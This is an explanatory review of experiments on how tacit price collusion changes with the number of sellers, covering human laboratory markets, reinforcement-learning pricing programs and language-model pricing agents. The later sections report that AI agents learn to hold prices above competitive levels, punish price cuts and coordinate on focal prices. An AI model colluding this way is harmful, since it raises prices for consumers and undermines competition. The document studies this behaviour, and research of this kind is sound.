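It is much less certain that collusion falls when a group grows from three to four than when it grows from two to four. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combines a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants in total. It concludes that collusion falls from two to three and again from three to four, under both Bertrand and Cournot competition, and adds that earlier research had been unable to confirm the second fall. Horstmann's doctoral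 thesis, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (2016), also reported a meta-analysis and two experiments, but concluded that groups of three and four were equally competitive. Because such similar research led to different conclusions, the difference between groups of three and four is probably small.

Another experiment in the thesis, with 240 students in 96 markets, compared only two and three sellers. Across four kinds of market, the average profit gain ranged from 0.53 to 0.86 with two sellers and from 0.23 to 0.68 with three. Three sellers colluded less than two in every kind of market. Under price competition, though, they still earned at least half of the extra profit that a joint monopoly would have brought, so three firms do not always compete as hard as Huck and colleagues found.

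In half of these markets, the sellers decided simultaneously in rounds. In the other half, which ran in continuous time, they could change their price or quantity whenever they liked and saw the effect within a fifth of a second. Horstmann found that the profit gain was about 0.20 lower in continuous time, although theory suggests that collusion should be easier when a cheat faces immediate retaliation. That estimate is statistically weak, but there is stronger evidence that prices and quantities were also closer to competitive levels, by about 0.11 on the same scale.

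### Does more time undo the effect?

Most of these experiments last between ten and sixty rounds, and people may need longer to learn to collude. In *From imitation to collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) ran Cournot markets for 1,200 periods, each only four seconds long so that they would all fit into a session. The players did not know how quantities determined profits, but after every period they saw what each firm had produced and earned.

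This information encourages players to copy whoever earned most, which hurts the group in a Cournot market. All firms receive the same price, so as long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces most also earns most. If the others copy it, total output rises and the price falls towards cost. The markets became very competitive within 50 periods, as in earlier studies. But after about 100 periods output began to fall, and it kept falling past the Nash quantity.

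According to the 2013 version of *From Imitation to Collusion*, pairs ended up almost fully collusive, and groups of three moved far towards collusion on average. The players had stopped copying the most profitable firm. Instead, they matched the average quantity of the others, and they kept changing output in the same direction while profit rose and turned back when it fell. Matching works as a punishment when a firm expands, because its rivals soon expand too, and as forgiveness once the firm cuts back. The players never worked out their best response to each other's output, so they can hardly have planned a textbook price war.

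Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also called *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with six two-firm and six four-firm markets. They used linear demand and kept each group together for all 1,200 periods, whereas the original study reshuffled the groups after 400. Keeping groups together should have made collusion more likely. The table gives average total output.

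| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Joint monopoly | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 66.0 | 79.2 |
| Walrasian outcome | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Observed, periods 1–50 | 74.5 | 116.2 |
| Observed, periods 401–800 | 59.0 | 91.0 |
| Observed, periods 801–1,200 | 58.6 | 89.0 |

Output fell in both pairs and groups of four, but in groups of four it stopped falling after about 600 periods and stayed above the Nash quantity. Over the last 400 periods, the profit gain works out at about 0.33 for pairs and −0.77 for groups of four.

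Few individual markets were close to the averages. Three of the pairs held the joint monopoly output, and the other three settled near the Nash quantity. Among the groups of four, three stayed near the Walrasian outcome throughout, and one came close to the joint monopoly output at around period 800 before it went back to competing. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that four firms remain "many" even after 1,200 periods, but with only six markets of each size, they cannot rule out that an occasional group of four would collude permanently. The two studies also used different demand curves, so they do not show that the limit for collusion after long play lies exactly between three and four firms.

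Imitation appears in price competition as well. *24* reports an experiment with groups of two, three and four sellers whose unit costs rise with output, a setting in which many prices can be equilibria. Average prices were lower with more sellers, and the most common market price in groups larger than two was 24, which gives the paper its title. A simple model of imitation reproduces this and predicts that prices would reach the Walrasian level in the long run. Imitation is therefore enough to explain why larger groups converged on a common price without talking.

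### Incentives or coordination

The critical discount factor for Cournot competition rises only from 0.53 with two sellers to 0.61 with four. Sellers would not discount profits by 39 percent for arriving four seconds later, so by this measure a group of four in the long Heidelberg markets could sustain collusion about as easily as a pair. The observed break in collusion is far sharper than the small rise in the threshold would suggest.

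The threshold assumes that the market has no known end, but in many experiments the players know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to hold back from cheating in that round, so cheating in the round before can't lose them any future cooperation. By the same reasoning, no one should collude in any round, however many sellers there are. Pairs collude anyway, so in these experiments the thresholds are a rough measure of the temptation to cheat and don't predict whether sellers will collude.

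Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, avoided the problem by ending their markets at random. After the twentieth round, each round had a five-in-six chance of leading to another, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. Two, four, six or eight sellers set prices from 0 to 100, production cost nothing, and the cheapest seller served all 300 customers. Six groups of each size played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each decision. The table shows the average selling price, excluding the first five rounds.

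| Sellers | Critical discount factor | Price without messages | Price with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

With a discount factor of 0.83, four sellers could have sustained a price of 100. They averaged 6 when they could not communicate and 81 when they could exchange messages. The messages were not binding and did not change how profits were determined, so it is hard to explain the increase by incentives. Without messages, the groups of four seem to have lacked a way to settle on a high price together and to trust each other to keep it.

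A further test by Fonseca and Normann supports this. Six other groups of four could use messages only in the first phase, but they still sold at 67 on average after the messages stopped. Control groups that never had messages sold at 5.7 in their second phase, so practice alone does not explain the high prices. Groups that already had an arrangement could mostly maintain it without talking.

The thresholds also do not explain why eight sellers colluded. They needed a discount factor of 0.88, so they should not have been able to sustain collusion, but with messages they still averaged 55. Their price fell significantly over the phase, so some of the collusion might have disappeared in a longer market. Promises may also have carried a moral weight that the theory leaves out. The averages for larger groups again cover very different markets, with some near 100 and others near zero.

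When sellers could not communicate, the average price they asked rose from 18 in groups of four to 23 in groups of six and 29 in groups of eight, while the price at which goods sold fell. Fonseca and Normann attribute this to sellers who posted high prices as a signal to the others, which fails if even one seller ignores it.

The main evidence for the role of incentives comes from *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, which separates the number of sellers from what each stands to gain. In an ordinary Cournot market, a seller's price depends on the sum of its rivals' output. The experiment added markets where it depends on the average, scaled so that a single rival affects the price as much as three would. Pairs and groups of three then have the same incentives as a group of four, and the critical discount factor from the earlier calculation is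 0.61 for every group size. The 360 participants played for 20 rounds.

In the ordinary markets, pairs produced 2 percent more than the Nash quantity and groups of four produced 30 percent more, which is the usual number effect. With equal incentives, output was 98 percent of the Nash quantity for two sellers, 99 percent for three and 100 percent for four, and profits did not differ significantly either. The paper cites a similar result on public goods from 1988, when Isaac and Walker found that people contributed less to a common fund as their group grew from four to ten. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held constant what each person got back from a contribution.

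This is strong evidence about average output, but weaker evidence about why collusion breaks down, because there was little collusion to begin with. Even the pairs in the ordinary markets earned 340 points a round, less than the 386 they would have earned at the Nash equilibrium. Most of the effect of group size came from groups of four that overproduced. The paper shows that players who make random mistakes, but less often make mistakes that lose more points, would overproduce in this way without any thought of retaliation. Twenty rounds may also have been too few for collusion to develop, because output in the long markets began to fall only after about a hundred periods.

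Some of its other findings fit better with coordination. With equal incentives, individual sellers in pairs chose a collusive quantity in 5.8 rounds out of 20, against 4.1 in groups of three and 3.0 in groups of four. Smaller groups made more extreme choices in both directions, so the averages were similar across group sizes. The labels on the quantities also affected output, because players liked to choose the number 10. Output was lower when 10 stood for a fairly low quantity than when it stood for a fairly high one. The difference was about 9 percent of the Nash quantity, which was larger than the effect of the number of sellers.

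The experiments suggest that incentives explain part of why groups of four compete harder than pairs, particularly why they often produce more than the Nash quantity. The typed messages are better evidence about sustained high prices, because they turned groups of four from competitors into colluders without changing any payoff. When one seller in a pair raises its price, only the other has to follow, whereas in a group of four, following a leader is profitable only if the other two sellers also follow.

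### Cartels and merger decisions

These findings are hard to check in real industries. Tacit collusion leaves no written agreement, and outsiders rarely know what the competitive price would have been. Records of illegal cartels exist, but they do not show the simple pattern found in the laboratory. Fonseca and Normann cite Posner, who found in 1970 that many of the cartels he studied came from industries that few people would call highly concentrated. They also cite a later survey by Levenstein and Suslow, which found no simple relationship between concentration and collusion.

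One possible reason is in their own data. The messages raised the price by 43 points for two sellers, 75 for four, 63 for six and 54 for eight. If talking risks a fine, firms should talk where they gain the most from it. Two firms may already earn enough from tacit collusion that talking is not worth the risk, so few of the cartels that authorities catch would be duopolies, even if duopolies collude most. If so, cartel records are a poor guide to how tacit collusion depends on the number of firms.

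European merger control provides another kind of field evidence. When two firms want to merge, the European Commission considers, among other things, whether the merger would make it easier for the remaining firms to collude tacitly. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2011) used past decisions to estimate the rule the Commission appeared to apply. According to Fonseca and Normann, they concluded that the Commission treats tacit collusion as confined to duopolies in its merger policy. This agrees with the laboratory results, but it is evidence of what officials expect, since they decide before they can see how the merged industry behaves. If they based their expectations on the same theory and experiments, it is not independent evidence either.

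## Do reinforcement-learning agents collude less as their number grows?

In simulated markets, reinforcement-learning agents mostly collude less as their number grows, but how quickly collusion fades depends on the learning algorithm. Four simple Q-learning programs still earn more than half of the extra profit that a joint monopoly would bring. Newer programs built on neural networks usually end up near competitive prices once there are five to seven of them. There is little evidence on larger markets because, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out, research on algorithmic collusion mostly concerns duopolies.

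### Two, three and four Q-learning programs

Most later work starts from the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Each seller offers one product, which costs 1 a unit to make. The share of customers who buy from seller i is

share of i = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

where the sum runs over all sellers and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Every program chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. It remembers only the prices of the previous round and has a discount factor of 0.95. For each number of sellers, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions. A session ended once no program had changed its preferred price in any row of its table for 100,000 rounds.

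The average profit gain was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The last two columns of the table show the prices these gains imply under the demand formula if all sellers charge the same steady price. These prices are approximate because some sessions ended in price cycles or unequal prices.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Profit gain | Price charged | Rise above competitive price |
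|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.85 | 1.77 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.64 | 1.66 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 | 1.63 | 0.30 |

The profit gain fell by a third, but the programs held prices about as far above the competitive benchmark with four sellers as with two. Customers paid less in the larger markets only because the benchmark was lower. Each new seller also brings a new product, which raises the price a monopolist would charge, so the same price rise counts as a smaller profit gain. The apparent effect of the number of sellers in this experiment therefore depends on whether collusion is measured by profit gain or by how far prices exceed the benchmark.

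Calvano and colleagues also repeated their test of forcing one program to cut its price, with three and four programs in the market. The others still punished the cut, and the price wars tended to be longer and harsher than in a duopoly. The researchers note that, as the number of programs grew, collusion seemed to decline more slowly than in experiments with people.

### Why more sellers make learning harder

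Smaller profit shares do not explain the fall in the profit gain. Under a grim trigger, the critical discount factor in this market is about 0.39 for two sellers, 0.56 for four and 0.75 for ten. The programs' discount factor is 0.95, so even ten of them could sustain the monopoly price. But they first have to learn to do so, and each additional seller makes that harder.

One reason is the size of the table. With m possible prices and a memory of one round, n sellers can produce mⁿ combinations of past prices, and the table needs a row for each. Each row has m cells, so the table has mⁿ⁺¹ cells in total. With 15 prices, that is 3,375 cells for two sellers, 50,625 for three, 759,375 for four and about 8.6 trillion for ten.

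Q-learning updates one cell per round, so most of a large table remains untouched. Calvano and colleagues measure exploration by the expected number of times a program would visit a given cell through random choices alone. In their main setting, this number is about 20 with two sellers. The same reasoning gives about 1 with three sellers and 0.05 with four, so with four sellers random choices would never reach most cells.

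A cell that the program rarely visits keeps roughly its starting value. At a learning rate of 0.15, the starting value has a weight of 85 percent in the cell's value after one visit and about 4 percent after 20. Calvano and colleagues set the starting values to the profit a program would earn if its rivals always chose prices at random. When they let three programs explore more and lowered the learning rate to match, the profit gain rose from 0.64 to about 0.75. About half of the drop from two sellers to three therefore came from too little exploration.

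Starting values may matter even more. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, ran Q-learning programs in the same market but set every starting value in their tables to zero. The profit gain was 0.67 with two sellers, 0.30 with three and 0.27 with four. Hettich attributes the lower duopoly figure to the zeros. The gap between the two experiments is wider with three sellers than with two, as one would expect if larger tables keep more of their starting values. But the rate of random choices also fell about twice as fast in Hettich's runs, so the zeros may not explain the whole difference.

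The other difficulty is that each program's exploration disturbs the others. Suppose each seller's program picks a random price in one round out of a hundred. With two sellers, a random price occurs about every 50 rounds, and with ten, about every ten rounds. In the duopoly experiments, a price war took five to seven rounds to die down, so ten sellers would hardly have returned to high prices before another random price disturbed them. Each seller would also find it harder to tell whether its own price or another seller's exploration had changed its profit.

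Programs cannot learn to collude while their rivals still choose prices mostly at random, because such rivals do not punish anyone. The best response to them is the price that earns the most in the current round. In many simulations prices therefore fall towards the competitive level at first and rise only as the random choices become rarer. If the random choices stay frequent enough, collusion may never develop. Bichler and colleagues cite a study of Q-learning in Bertrand markets that found no collusion when the programs explored enough.

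### Summarising what the rivals did

A program can use a summary of past choices instead of a separate row for every combination of prices. Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 experiment, in which programs restricted output even without memory, used such a summary in markets with up to six firms. The price in their Cournot market depends only on total output, so each program needed to observe only its own last quantity and its rivals' total. With six firms and 15 possible quantities, this summary has 1,065 states, while a full record of every firm's last quantity would have more than 11 million.

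*Deep Q-learning of prices in oligopolies* (Dawid, Harting and Neugart, 2024) reports that output in the experiment from *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) was well below the competitive benchmark for every number of firms from two to six. In Cournot experiments with people, by contrast, groups of four or five typically produce the benchmark quantity or more. But Waltman and Kaymak describe collusion that arises without any punishment mechanism, so their result does not show that six programs can learn to deter one another from expanding output.

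Deep Q-learning, a more general solution to the growing table, replaces it with a neural network, called a deep Q-network, that takes the last prices as input and estimates the value of each possible price. When the program learns from one situation, its estimates for similar situations change too. Hettich's network had 1,647 adjustable numbers for two sellers and would need only 1,903 for ten.

Hettich used these programs to simulate markets with up to ten sellers. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, and the programs maximised their average profit without discounting future profits. In a duopoly the profit gain over the last 5,000 rounds was 0.63. It fell to 0.30 with three sellers and below 0.20 with four. Hettich concludes that collusion disappears by the time there are seven sellers, if not sooner. Larger networks, runs of 500,000 rounds and an improved version of the algorithm did not raise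 the profit gain significantly.

Changing what the programs observed made more difference. When Hettich replaced the list of individual prices with the average, lowest and highest price of the previous round, the profit gain was 0.57 with three sellers, 0.36 with four and 0.27 with five, although it still approached zero in larger markets. The programs therefore colluded more when they had less detail, whereas in theory sellers collude less easily when they cannot see who cut the price. Hettich suggests that the summary may have helped because the programs no longer had to distinguish real price cuts from small fluctuations. Each market size had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

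Dawid and colleagues also used deep Q-learning in this market, with 500,000 rounds of training and 100 runs for each number of sellers. Two sellers came very close to the monopoly outcome, with a profit gain of 0.96, and three did about as well. With four sellers, outcomes varied widely. About a fifth of runs ended near the competitive benchmark and about a tenth near the monopoly price. With five sellers, most runs ended close to the competitive benchmark.

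They then varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded, testing 400 combinations for five sellers. The average profit gain was below 0.2 in every combination, so the competitive result is unlikely to depend on one unlucky choice of settings.

In both deep Q-learning experiments, collusion was largely absent from bigger markets, but the results for three sellers differ greatly. One difference in method is that Hettich's programs learned from random samples of their last 5,000 rounds, while those of Dawid and colleagues normally learned only from the latest round. When Dawid and colleagues switched to random samples of past rounds, most runs with four sellers had a profit gain below 0.3. How the programs learn from past rounds can therefore change the number of sellers at which collusion fades.

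### A newer algorithm with a smaller number effect

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested soft actor-critic, a more recent algorithm that uses separate neural networks to choose prices and to estimate their value. It can choose any price in a range instead of one of 15, and it learns where to explore more and where less. Frick trained the programs for 50,000 rounds, which would take about six years with hourly price changes, and ran 100 simulations with two sellers and 100 with three.

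Over the last 5,000 rounds, the profit gain averaged about 0.30 with two sellers and 0.25 with three. Runs with two sellers ranged from 0.10 to 0.60, so the small difference between the averages is a poor guide to any particular market. With four sellers, the profit gain was lower still and learning took longer.

Frick also forced one program to charge, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most in that round. If this left the program no better off once its rivals had responded, Frick counted the outcome as equilibrium play. The share of equilibrium play was 36 percent with two sellers and 30 percent with three. The uncertainty range for two sellers runs from 30 to 43 percent, so the difference is only weak evidence that the number of sellers matters. With four sellers, a sizeable share of these forced price cuts became unprofitable only after about 100,000 rounds.

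Passing the test does not prove collusion either. Two sellers passed in 41 percent of the tests after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level. A program that charges close to the competitive price has little to gain from changing it. Many of the programs that failed were close to passing, though, since profitable price cuts typically gained them only hundredths of a percent.

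### Where the experiments found punishment

Researchers dispute whether even two learning programs truly collude, and there is less evidence for larger numbers of sellers. Calvano and colleagues found punishment among two, three and four Q-learning programs. Frick found it among two and three soft actor-critic programs in the sessions that passed the test, and reports that it also emerges among four, but later. Hettich found it between two deep Q-learning programs, whose prices returned nearly to their old level within five rounds of a forced price cut. None of these experiments showed punishment among five or more programs.

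Dawid and colleagues examined how two programs reached high prices. Each program followed the other's price increases after a short delay until both were near the monopoly price, much as people matched their rivals in the long Cournot experiments. The researchers did not force any price cuts to see whether the programs would match those too. Matching cuts could discourage undercutting, but it could also be the ordinary competitive response that Dorner describes, so the high profits with two and three sellers in this experiment are seeming collusion.

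Programs can also earn high profits without punishing rivals. Frick reports that another algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, had a profit gain above 0.8 after only 5,000 rounds in the same market. Those programs charged high prices whatever their rivals did. A rival able to adapt could therefore undercut them without provoking retaliation.

### Comparing the figures

The table below shows average profit gains by number of sellers. It leaves out Waltman and Kaymak's experiment, which used quantities instead of prices. A dash means no figure is available.

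| Experiment | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers | 5 sellers | 7 to 10 sellers | Evidence of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.56 | – | – | 2, 3 and 4 sellers |
| Hettich, Q-learning starting from zeros | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.27 | – | – | not reported |
| Hettich, deep Q-learning | 0.63 | 0.30 | below 0.20 | below 0.20 | about 0 | 2 sellers |
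| Hettich, deep Q-learning with summarised prices | above 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.27 | below 0.20, approaching 0 | not reported |
| Dawid and colleagues, deep Q-learning | 0.96 | close to 1 | widely spread | close to 0 | – | not tested |
| Frick, soft actor-critic | 0.30 | 0.25 | lower | – | – | 2, 3 and 4 sellers |

Each row shows roughly how profit gain changes with the number of sellers for one algorithm. Comparing algorithms within a column is much less informative, even though every experiment uses nearly the same market and the same formula for profit gain. For example, soft actor-critic's lower figure for two sellers does not show that it is safer than Q-learning.

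Calvano and colleagues trained their programs until the programs stopped changing, which takes hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, while Frick stopped after 50,000. Frick's average also includes runs in which the programs had not learned to punish, and it comes from rounds in which they were still varying their prices to explore. Dawid and colleagues switched exploration off before measuring profits. A low profit gain can therefore mean that the programs compete, that they have not finished learning, or that they are still exploring.

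Profit gains above zero can also arise without collusion. Frick puts the profit gain from choosing prices uniformly at random at 0.40, more than the soft actor-critic programs earned on average. In the duopoly of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers would have a profit gain of about 0.12 if both charged the lowest available price above the competitive one. The figures below 0.20 for larger markets may therefore reflect the spacing of the available prices as much as any collusion.

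The measure also changes along each row, because the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices widens as sellers join. This matters for Calvano and colleagues' results, because their programs raised prices by about the same amount in every market. Hettich's deep Q-learning programs still show an effect of number, since the same conversion gives a price rise of about 0.20 with two sellers and 0.13 with three.

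### When the additional seller does not learn

In nearly all of these experiments, adding a seller means adding another copy of the same learning program. Hettich also put two deep Q-learning programs in a market with a seller that followed a fixed rule of charging the previous round's lowest price, a type of rule popular on Amazon. The two learning programs had a profit gain of 0.73, similar to that in a duopoly and far above the 0.30 in a market with three learners.

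Hettich's explanation is that a fixed rule does not change while the others learn, so it adds little to the difficulty of coordinating. The particular rule may also have helped, because a seller that copies the lowest price matches any price cut in the next round, which reduces the gain from undercutting. Adding a seller with a different rule, such as always charging the competitive price, might have made coordinating harder. Under either explanation, the number of sellers alone does not determine how hard it is for the programs to collude.

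To collude, the programs also need to learn at a similar speed. When Hettich paired a deep Q-learning program with an ordinary Q-learning program for 100,000 rounds, the deep Q-learning program learned faster, undercut the other and earned more than its share of the monopoly profit. The ordinary program earned roughly the competitive profit. After a million rounds the ordinary program had caught up, and the pair colluded about as much as two identical programs. If firms replace their software more often than every million rounds, differences between the programs could prevent collusion even between two sellers.

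## Do language-model agents collude less as their number grows?

Language-model agents seem to collude less once four or more of them compete, but in one experiment three agents charged higher prices than two. There is less evidence than for reinforcement learning. Only one of the experiments below varied only the number of sellers, and it used a single model. Another suggests that the choice of language model can matter more than the number of sellers.

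### Two sellers as the starting point

Fish and colleagues tested pricing with only two sellers. They ran 21 markets under each of their two main instructions to GPT-4. Under the instruction that mentions undercutting, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, between a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The profit gain works out to about 0.55. Under the instruction that stresses profitability, prices in some runs exceeded the monopoly price.

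In February 2026 they ran 21 more markets with GPT-5.2, using the instruction that stresses profitability. The average price was 1.79. If both sellers had always charged that price, the profit gain would have been about 0.89, but the gain calculated from reported profits was only 0.43. Prices must therefore have varied a lot between sellers or between runs, so the average price alone is a poor measure of how well these agents collude.

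### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues tested groups of two, three, four and five agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, with ten runs for each group size. Every agent used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The prompt resembled that of Fish and colleagues, but it also stated the number of sellers and a discount factor of 0.95. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5 percent of the lowest one for 100 consecutive rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

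Reported prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. All four percentages use a competitive price of 1.47, which is correct only for two sellers because the competitive price in this market falls as sellers join. The table shows the results recalculated from the demand formula, using the correct competitive price for each number of sellers.

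| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Published rise | Rise above the correct benchmark | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

The profit gains are calculated as if all sellers charged the average price. For five sellers, Keppo and colleagues report only the lowest final-round price, averaged over the runs, so the typical price was probably a little higher.

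The correction changes the conclusion about larger markets. Five sellers did not end up close to competition, and four sellers kept prices about as far above the benchmark as two did. The profit gain still falls sharply after three sellers, but with five it is higher than in the deep Q-learning experiments, where it was below 0.20. Four people in a laboratory market rarely keep prices high without talking, so these agents may be able to collude in somewhat larger groups than people can.

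### Why three sellers charged more than two

The rise in price from two sellers to three is unlikely to be due to chance, since the averages differed by 0.20 and the standard deviation was under 0.03 for both market sizes. Part of the rise comes from the market, because a monopolist would charge 2.00 for three products and 1.92 for two. But the groups of three also reached the monopoly price, which the pairs did not.

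The three sellers may have reached the full monopoly profit partly by luck. With these demand settings, the monopoly price for three sellers is exactly 2.00, a round number and so an obvious choice for sellers who cannot talk to one another. One agent wrote that $2.00 was best because it matched its competitors' pricing.

Multiplying all prices by a constant would test this explanation. Fish and colleagues multiplied them by 3.2 in a third of their main runs and by 10 in another third, in case the model responded to particular numbers. At a scale of 3.2, the monopoly price for three sellers would be 6.40, so a preference for round numbers would no longer lead the model to it. Keppo and colleagues used only one scale. However, Dawid and colleagues also found that three deep Q-learning programs colluded about as well as two.

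### Why agreement took longer

Groups of two sellers met the 5 percent rule after 195 rounds on average, groups of three after 208 and groups of four after 542. Groups of five never met it within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues describe this as a delay in the onset of collusion. These averages include the 100 rounds of stable prices that the rule requires, so prices came together after about 95, 108 and 442 rounds.

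The rule detects agreement on a price, whether or not the price is collusive. When Keppo and colleagues gave both agents in a pair a discount factor of 0, the pair met the rule after 159 rounds at the competitive price of 1.47. Larger groups also have more trouble meeting the rule, because one stray price restarts the count. If each seller strayed in one round out of a hundred, a pair would have a 13 percent chance of getting through 100 rounds without a stray price, and a group of five would have less than a 1 percent chance. The five sellers' failure to meet the rule is therefore weak evidence that they were competing.

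Four sellers still took much longer than three. As with the Q-learning programs, a lack of patience cannot explain this. A language model also has no table that grows with each added seller. More sellers only make its prompt longer, since 100 rounds of history contain 500 prices with five sellers and 200 with two.

Keppo and colleagues think uncertainty about rivals is why larger groups collude less. In groups of three, the agents' written reasons were about staying in line with the others. In groups of four, they were more about testing prices, and in groups of five, about the danger that someone would undercut. This pattern is consistent with a coordination problem, but a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its price.

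Alternatively, the agents may have priced lower partly because they read in the prompt that they had four rivals. The model's training data probably included textbook claims that larger markets are more competitive. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the agents a false number of sellers.

### Five and six firms that choose quantities

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) also studied larger groups in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*. Their GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The agents saw the market's total output but not each rival's output, which in theory makes collusion harder with five firms than with two.

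In nine runs with two identical firms, average prices ranged from 10 percent to more than 80 percent above the competitive benchmark. In three runs with five firms of unequal size, they were 12 to 32 percent above it. A market with six firms gave similar results. These percentages use the correct benchmark for each market. But the larger markets also had unequal firms, so the number of firms alone may not explain the lower prices.

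The four largest of the five firms produced less than the benchmark quantity. The smallest, with 5 percent of the market, produced more than the benchmark, and its profit was more than twice the competitive level. The outsider in Selten's cartel model gains in the same way.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents restricted output deliberately. GPT-4 had found the competitive quantity in all three runs against a rival that always produced the benchmark quantity, and in all three against one that always gave its best response to the previous round. The agents' investment choices were also close to optimal, so it is unlikely that they were simply unable to optimise. But a rival that follows a fixed rule is easier to learn about than another language model that is also changing its behaviour. Nobody forced an agent to expand its output to see whether the others would retaliate, so the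 high prices are best treated as apparent collusion.

### Which differences between agents weaken collusion

Firms in a real market may give their agents different aims, data or software. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences in pairs, again with ten runs each. The profit gains in the table are calculated as before.

| Pair | Average price | Rise above competitive price | Profit gain | Rounds to meet the 5 percent rule |
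|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 | 195 |
| Larger and smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 | 458 |
| Patient and short-sighted agent | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 | 141 |
| One agent without data on its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 | 151 |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | 0.38 | never |
| Language model and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | 0.12 | never |

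In the last two rows, the price is again the lowest one in the final round.

A difference in model size slowed the agents down but hardly changed the price. The smaller model had 14 billion parameters and the larger had 32 billion. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model kept its price fairly steady at around 1.82 for the first 344 rounds, while the smaller one experimented more. The smaller model eventually stayed between 1.80 and 1.85, and the larger one then settled at 1.75. Keppo and colleagues conclude that unequal ability can help agents collude by making one the leader and the other the follower.

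Differences in patience and data weakened collusion much more. In both tests, however, one agent was also less able to sustain collusion. The short-sighted agent had a discount factor of 0, so it had no reason to fear retaliation, and the agent without data could not tell when its rival had cut its price. Two equally uninformed agents might have colluded just as little. To show that the difference itself matters, an experiment would need to compare pairs of unlike agents with pairs of like agents that have the same average patience or information.

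The Q-learning programs came closest to eliminating collusion. Keppo and colleagues first trained them against each other until they settled, then paired one with a language model. Prices did not meet the 5 percent rule in any of 20 runs; the program kept learning in ten of them and had stopped in the other ten. They suggest that a Q-learning program cannot recognise a language model's attempts to signal a higher price. This incompatibility may be temporary, because Keppo's runs lasted only 1,000 rounds. When Hettich combined different kinds of program, they also failed to collude over 100,000 rounds but colluded after a million.

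Giving the same model different instructions mattered less. Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 agent the instruction that stresses profitability and its rival the instruction that mentions undercutting, and both still charged more than the competitive price. The first agent charged more than its rival and earned less. It also charged less than it did when both agents had its instruction.

An agent that never restrains itself can have a larger effect if it controls enough of the market. In the five-firm market, Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the largest firm's language model with a program that always gave its best response to the previous round. Prices moved towards the benchmark and came very close to it when the two largest firms, which together held 60 percent of the market, both used such programs.

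### Four sellers with different language models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* studies markets in which four sellers use models from different companies. Because every market has four sellers, it cannot show how the number of sellers affects collusion. It uses the cheapest models available in September 2026 from Google (gemini-3.1-flash-lite), Anthropic (claude-haiku-4-5), OpenAI (gpt-5-nano) and DeepSeek (deepseek-flash), with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the agents received a shortened version of the instruction that stresses profitability. The table shows averages for the last 50 rounds. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

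| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs with settled prices, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
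| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

With four sellers in every market, the profit gain differed by 0.94 between Claude and GPT. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, going from two sellers to five lowered the profit gain by 0.55. The choice of model therefore made more difference than adding three sellers. GPT's profit gain was negative because in most runs its agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers, not because the agents competed.

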